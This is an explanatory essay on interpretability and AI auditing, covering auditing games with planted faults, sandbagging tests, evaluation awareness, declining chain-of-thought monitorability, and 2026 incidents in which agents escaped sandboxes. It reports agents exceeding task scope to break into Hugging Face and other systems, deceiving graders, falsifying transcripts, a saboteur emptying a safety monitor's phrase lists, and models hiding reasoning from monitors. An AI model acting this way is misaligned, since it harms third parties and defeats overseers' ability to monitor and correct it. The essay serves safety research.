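- Advanced AI might be only two to five years away, which favoured work that would pay off soon.

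One case from Anthropic particularly impressed the team, and Nanda put it first in a talk about the change. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8 per cent is not a true rate, since the subtraction suppressed the recognition only partly and could have had side effects, but it was enough to show that the perfect score could not be trusted.

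Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, let alone within ten years, and complained that much of the safety field no longer tries to solve misalignment. Another replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements. A third did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought such improvements could still greatly reduce the risk. Their disagreement resembles the one between the prevention claim and the reduction claim. Google DeepMind does not rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, and calls it one bet among several.

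Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long tried to fully understand networks by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Its priorities had since shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing what models compute. Lindsey's reasons concern urgent need more than failed methods. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need tools that read activations directly. Investigators also had to find out what drove Claude and other AI systems to carry out cyberattacks on real people and systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

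Two of the leading teams in the field now put more of their effort into specific questions about specific models, though neither change shows that an MRI for AI is impossible. The notes to Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda describe a similarly modest hope, that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, which would still miss nearly a fifth, should help people "muddle through" if they also use other methods.

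### Evidence that networks are easier to read

While the laboratories were narrowing their aims, other researchers argued that full understanding was closer than it seemed. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, argues that the field misread that evidence. The best-known confusing neuron, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now attributes most such confusion to flaws in the model's design and weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret.

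Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate pole. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix several jobs have one original job that branched out. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

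The claim attracted attention outside the research community. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model could use a description to tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart two closely related passages.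 Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme points in a similar direction, although it does not represent a new strategy for the company's interpretability team. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a small Llama model is activated by texts that seem unrelated, some about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and others about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

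Understanding each part of a model does not guarantee understanding the whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's zeroing test on 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A 1,000-token answer from the largest model would therefore involve about 286 million neuron activations. AI agents could label them all, but somebody would still have to work out what they do in combination, because a plan to deceive a supervisor might consist entirely of neurons for ordinary things such as supervisors, files and delays.

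inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left one block of its model untouched, and that counting this block raises the share of neurons kept from about 8 to about 18 per cent. It has not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether these findings hold for models whose designs are secret, though the post expects at least some of them to carry over.

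Practical tests of neurons have given mixed results so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models did worse on questions about the subject, but most of the removal methods tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without deleting it.

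## Experiments with planted faults

Researchers often do not know the right answer when a fault arises by accident, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, so they test detection methods on faults they have planted themselves. They call a deliberately faulty model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. In an auditing game, investigators try to find the fault without being told what it is.

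### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams of people to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The objective concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have biases, and Anthropic had trained the model to exploit them and keep quiet about it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later repeated the training on an openly available model. Their *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* follows the same three stages:

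1. Anthropic trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that end by recommending a film.
2. It trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal its objective, partly through reinforcement learning. It left five biases out of this stage.
3. It trained the model to resist questions designed to make it confess.

The five omitted biases tested whether the model had learned a general aim or a list of habits. In the replication it exploited those five too, so what it had learned was closer to a general aim.

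*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger experiment, reports that three of the four teams in the earlier experiment found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools led to success. The interpretability work also had an unusual advantage, because Anthropic had trained its sparse autoencoder on this model's activations and on the documents that planted the fault. If a fault were accidental, nobody would know which documents mattered.

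AI agents can replay the game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13 per cent of runs and often stuck to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability and searching the training data were both important for winning. However, Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

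Two black-box techniques, which prompt the model to write as somebody other than the assistant, such as the user, almost never worked on the open replication. On Anthropic's model, they had exposed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples. A sparse autoencoder with no special training contained a feature that became active when the replication exploited several different biases, but the same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical writing. Since no team played the game with the replication, it is unclear whether an investigator would have drawn the right conclusion from this feature.

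### AuditBench

Testing a method on one fault in one model cannot show how well it works in general. For AuditBench, released in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 faults, including constant flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each fault in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in four ways, producing 56 models.

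Sheshadri and colleagues taught models a fault with either 40,000 invented documents that described it or 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which made them too easy to audit. The researchers therefore collected confessions, had another model rewrite them without the admission, and trained the faulty models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and these models hid their faults better.

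The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the fault. Each combination of model and tool was tested in 16 runs. The baseline agent, which could only chat, succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

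There were five white-box tools:

- a sparse autoencoder
- a "logit lens", which translates activations midway through the network directly into words
- an "activation oracle", a kind of activation verbaliser that answers questions
- steering towards honesty
- steering towards the kind of response a model gives when the auditor forces it to begin with a confession.

Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had made the model.

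| How the model learned the fault | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten confessions | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Rewritten confessions | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Rewritten confessions, with the originals as examples to avoid | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Rewritten confessions, with the originals as examples to avoid | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

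The tools differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the first group, honesty steering lowered success by 11 percentage points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 on average. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads. Activation oracles and the other form of steering were the most useful, while the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little overall.

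The sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case. Some models argued against AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the first group, the chat-only auditor discovered this in one of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, which displayed features for AI governance and criticism of government, the auditor discovered it in eight. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

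The best tools overall were black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. The most successful gave the faulty model fragments of ordinary text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised success to 58 per cent. The main confound is that a model trained on documents about its own fault tends to continue a fragment with similar material, so the tool may be detecting how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the fault. The tool succeeded in 87 per cent of runs on the first group, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Average success across all tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group to 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

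The auditing agent's weaknesses may also have made the white-box tools look worse than they are. When the agent audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A more capable auditor might have followed up this strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault.

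### Telling faulty models from sound ones

Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The earlier deception example assumed a 20 per cent starting chance and a 5 per cent false alarm rate. With those figures, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault to about 11 per cent if the audit caught 51.3 per cent of faulty models, but only to 17 per cent if it caught 22.2 per cent.

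In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) deliberately included models that did not sandbag, meaning that they did not conceal their true abilities during a test. A team trained two of the five models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models harmless quirks, such as frequent use of double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

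The investigators spent 160 person-hours on black-box methods and on probes for deception, and classified one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the investigators found them hard to trust. Five models are too few to give a precise success rate, since someone who flipped a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19 per cent of the time.

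The investigators' most effective method was to train a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored its full ability and involved no interpretability. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved as well, so this was an unreliable way to identify sandbaggers. But a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to identify them, as long as the training reliably brings out the hidden ability.

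Investigators did much better when the faulty models did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two sound versions. One researcher, working with an automated auditor that examined only behaviour, classified all five correctly within two hours. The chance of classifying all five correctly by coin flip is 1 in 32.

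The automated auditor on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded damning behaviour by the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 conversations per model. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. In one, a saboteur asked to repair a crashing safety monitor did so by emptying its lists of deceptive phrases. An audit that missed such behaviour would be nearly worthless, so the experiment sets a minimum standard. It does not show how well the same audit would work on a model that misbehaved subtly or recognised the test.

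### When a model mentions its fault

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (October 2026) reported a test with faults that a medical AI system might plausibly acquire. They trained versions of an open Llama model to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients or to give Asian patients low doses. They kept 163 models in which the bias mostly disappeared when they changed the patient's description.

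An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers, could ask the model more questions, and then described any bias it found. A separate model scored the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, Wang and colleagues audited the same models with black-box access alone and with each of three white-box tools added: honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and the Jacobian lens.

Black-box success depended heavily on whether a model revealed its bias in its chain of thought. When models gave the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79 per cent of the time, sex 44 per cent and age 9 per cent. The auditor was best at finding the race bias and worst at finding the age bias. Across models, how often the bias was revealed correlated with black-box success at ρ = 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. The study covers only three biases, so other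 differences between the biases could account for much of this correlation.

All three white-box tools helped with the race bias. In one audit, the Jacobian lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor correctly concluded that the model was giving Asian patients too little medicine. But honesty steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 points. One steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the case. In one attempt, the auditor spent its whole budget on an imaginary link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the effect of age.

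Interpretability would be most valuable for faults that models leave out of their written reasoning, but here it helped most with the bias they mentioned most often. This result is discouraging, though careless auditing may partly explain it. The auditor used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had black-box access, so a more persistent investigator might have found more with or without the extra tools.

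### How the planting changes the result

Researchers can plant the same fault in several ways, and some leave much clearer traces than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, so any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would come mostly from how they had planted it.

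Activation oracles identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time in models trained on it directly. The rate was 16 per cent in new models that Szablewski and colleagues trained on the outputs of the first ones, a process called distillation. They suspect that material written to teach a quirk has an unnatural style that leaves its own traces in a model, whereas the outputs of a model that already has the quirk look more ordinary.

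They also tried to imitate how a fault might arise in practice by altering part of a model's original training data instead of adding a separate training stage afterwards. Activation oracles found these quirks only about 11 per cent of the time. The best results generally came from comparing a model with a version from before it had the quirk, which the developer of a real frontier model may not have. The experiments used models with about a billion weights, far smaller than commercial ones, but they still give reason to suspect that much of the earlier success with planted faults came from convenient ways of planting them.

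Planting can also make a fault artificially hard to find. Wang and colleagues retested a published set of models that made yes-or-no recommendations about buying cars. Training on one-word answers had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation, and when an auditor asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reason. Among the models with cake, food and submarine quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge. A tool can therefore fail because training damaged the model, and such a failure is weak evidence of how the tool would work on an undamaged one.

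Wang and colleagues propose that a model organism should display its fault under the right conditions, keep its other abilities, and write and compute much as it did before. One way to achieve this is to mix the faulty model's weights with the original's:

*W* = (1 − *q*) × *W*₀ + *q* × *W*₁.

*W*₀ stands for the original weights, *W*₁ for the faulty ones and *q* for the faulty model's share. In one model with the age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias intact while the model's other behaviour moved back towards normal. This makes the test more realistic by several measures, but nobody knows whether the result resembles a fault that training would produce on its own.

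A similar doubt applies to concealment. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to plan it in writing. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might adapt to the investigators' methods and be harder to catch. The published success rates could therefore understate or overstate how often investigators would catch such a model.

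Model organisms are not superintelligences, and a superintelligence might conceal a fault in ways that no researcher has thought to train. The experiments can support the reduction claim for present-day models, because investigators find some faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. But the experiments offer little support for the prevention claim, because a method that misses most simple faults in a model of modest ability would have to improve enormously before anyone could rely on it against a far more capable system.

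### Faults that nobody planted

Ordinary training can supply more natural test cases, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning run whose developers checked their training tasks by examining the model's recorded attempts, and made 305 fixes. One set of programming tasks revealed the names of hidden tests, and another included the correct solution in the project's file history.

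*Avalon-M1* also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models which learned reward hacks in real coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly, including by sabotage. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* sets out to reproduce that result with open models, because outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's weights or training tasks. Models like these would make better subjects for an auditing game, since the researchers would know where the misbehaviour came from without having written it.

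In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI system searched a model's responses for anything unexpected, such as a coding error, and then edited the prompt to see what made the behaviour more or less common. In one case, a model made a mistake because the names of two parameters were misleading. A second AI system then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some versions saw only the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because each had helped in earlier games with planted faults.

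None of the tools improved the predictions. They usually picked up both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which were already visible in the conversation, but they almost never indicated that this part of the prompt had caused the behaviour. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

Most of the behaviours were simple, and an investigator could have established their causes by editing the prompt, without interpretability tools. The tools may be more useful for investigating deliberate deception, which a model might represent more distinctly. They can also offer some evidence of what information a model had at the time, which this test did not measure. Anthropic frequently uses such tools in its published assessments of new models. Karvonen and colleagues still consider them valuable for these assessments, but advise treating any claim about the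 cause of a model's behaviour as only suggestive if it rests on a reading of activations alone.

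## What deployed models and incidents show

The unplanted behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied was mostly minor. During 2026, frontier models also misbehaved in more serious ways, sometimes inside other people's computer systems. Such a case casts doubt on a safeguard's design if the safeguard was running and missed the danger, but it is mainly evidence about the developer if nobody had switched the safeguard on.

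### A lower score from a more suspicious model

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether they will use things outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) also reports the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

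The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can score highly and still misbehave in ordinary use.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that suspicion of a test prevents all misbehaviour in a share *r* of scenarios, and that the model misbehaves at a rate *u* in the rest. The test then records a rate of (1 − *r*) × *u*, so

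*u* = recorded rate / (1 − *r*).

The table applies this to the 3.1 per cent recorded for Mythos 5.2.

| Share of scenarios in which suspicion prevents misbehaviour | Rate of misbehaviour in the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is an extreme case. The 96 per cent comes from a different test, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. The 43 per cent comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. For Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored how strongly the internal readings tied awareness of a test to something the model did. The link was strong enough to count in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should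 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, some misbehaviour returned. Two details in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) make this less alarming. Steering the model along random directions had no such effect, and even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which had misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. But a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's testers told Claude models that they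 were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models were online and broke into real systems.

Some of the improvement since Mythos 5 is probably real. Opus 5.5 scored almost as well as Mythos 5.2 while showing less awareness of tests, so Mythos 5.2's extra awareness is unlikely to be the main reason for its low score. Test awareness could explain the whole fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent only if it prevented about 92 per cent of the misbehaviour seen in Mythos 5. Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by repeating the sandbox test with the model's test awareness suppressed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

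### When models stop writing down what they do

Developers also rely on the chain of thought as evidence of what a model is doing. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training error that made this evidence less useful. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

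After the error, someone who read only the reasoning would have missed more than one shortcut in three, up from about one in nine, while seeing what looked like a large improvement. The penalty had partly trained the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, much as training against a probe can move a concept to where the probe does not detect it. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A mistake elsewhere in training, rather than the monitoring method itself, had damaged the evidence that monitoring depends on. But developers who rely on the chain of thought have to avoid this mistake in every training run, even when a cleaner-looking transcript would be easier to defend.

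Written reasoning can also become less informative without any such mistake. AISI defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to assess how the ability to oversee AI was likely to change. By December, AISI had tested newer models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

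AISI found that frontier models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. They have also become better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, and at evading a monitor that sees only their actions. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pre-training. If that holds, developers will make monitoring models' written reasoning a weaker safeguard simply by building better models.

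AISI's tests measured what models can do when instructed, so they do not show how often models hide anything in ordinary use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that models still struggled to keep something out of very long reasoning, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring therefore still works in many cases, but a monitor's success rate on this year's models may not apply to next year's.

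### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox and switched off some safeguards so the test would show their full ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, though OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than customers get.

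The main events were as follows:

- **12 to 26 May:** During training, agents began leaving each other messages inside OpenAI's research systems. An internal team noticed this, along with some forbidden use of the internet.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
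- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI, which was investigating a further alert, found signs that its own agents were responsible and told Hugging Face.
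- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

Faulty test questions were partly to blame. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to use, and they sometimes earned a high score by doing so.

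The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the limits of their task. VandeHei and Allen quote one that wrote "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but continued anyway, noting that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This fits what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, since training for success had produced a persistence that OpenAI did not intend. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither OpenAI's account nor the outside investigators' suggests that they wanted power for its own sake.

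Several safeguards could have prevented or limited the breach. They were in very different states at the time.

| Safeguard | State before the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Running | Agents got out |
| Security alerts | Running | Two alerts led to investigations, but testing continued or soon resumed |
| Monitor reading the chain of thought | Not running on these tests | OpenAI says its later version would have raised the alarm |
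| Safeguards used in released products | Switched off for the test | OpenAI's later experiments suggest they would have greatly reduced the behaviour |
| Interpretability | No reported use | Unknown |

The sandbox clearly failed, and OpenAI's layers of control were too few or too closely connected. OpenAI concludes that companies should not completely trust any single control and need overlapping, independent ones, an approach known as defence in depth.

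OpenAI wrote in August that its "currently deployed" chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had revised and greatly expanded its monitoring after the incident, and its investigators had used hindsight to improve their searches for this kind of behaviour. A monitor that detects a known incident may do less well on the next one. OpenAI's claim is still plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

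An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The 27 June alert came about two weeks before the breach and the 5 July alert six days before, both far earlier than the warning OpenAI says the monitor would have given. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. In early July detection worked, but the repair did not last because responders had fixed the software without changing the model's tendency to look for another way out. The agents had already done the damage when OpenAI shut the model down.

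OpenAI has since changed its procedures so that staff who receive a severe alert can end an experiment. It also expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule could matter more than the quality of the monitor, but it will be hardest to follow when a pause would be expensive.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour, and two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned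 nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident, which was a reasonable precaution but prevented the investigators from running it under different conditions to see what caused the behaviour. METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and search its training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

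Even with this access, METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. METR concludes they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could deceive it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. A developer who accepted OpenAI's explanation might guard the answers better, but METR's explanation suggests the scoring needs attention too.

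METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which recorded actions the agents had not taken. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out more extensive tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different records.

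The agents made little effort to falsify their written reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, a policy Google also had but accidentally broke. If so, OpenAI's policy helped preserve the best evidence in the case.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents made mistakes that people took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR did not catch them lying but is not confident that it would have. Studies of correlated errors warn about this kind of shared weakness, and independence was especially important in this investigation.

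None of this evidence came from inside the model. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's describes any reading of the model's internals, and Henry found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" when he searched them. He concludes that the model "looked unreadable because it went unread", though he accepts that the available tools are immature. Interpretability might have helped settle the dispute about motive or check the agents' accounts of themselves. It was less necessary for raising the alarm, since the agents had stated their intentions plainly.

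### Incidents at Anthropic, AISI and Medicare

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some in which Claude had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January.

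Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search shows that a company can check its records at this scale if it decides to. However, one incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models.

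All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, whose environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, so the containment was faulty from the start. Anthropic had also switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests. METR is investigating these incidents too, on broader terms than at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

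In a test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing about two months later.

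Testing is a partial measure, and here it caused harm. Developers and governments need to know what a model can do at its most dangerous, so they remove some of its safeguards and give it difficult tasks. Tests of stronger models depend more on containment, so advocates of a halt can fairly say that this problem will get worse. That is not a reason to stop testing existing models, since an untested model may be released to millions of users. These tests need stronger containment than ordinary use does, but in these cases they had less protection.

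Anthropic has used interpretability to investigate this sort of misconduct. Its published assessment of Mythos 5 reports that when the model took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, its internal activity indicated that it was aware of doing something forbidden. Clearer instructions may help when a model does not realise it has crossed a boundary, but they may not fix a model that realises this and carries on.

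Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that such readings are limited as explanations. A reading that indicates awareness of wrongdoing is useful evidence about the model's state, but it does not explain why the model acted anyway.

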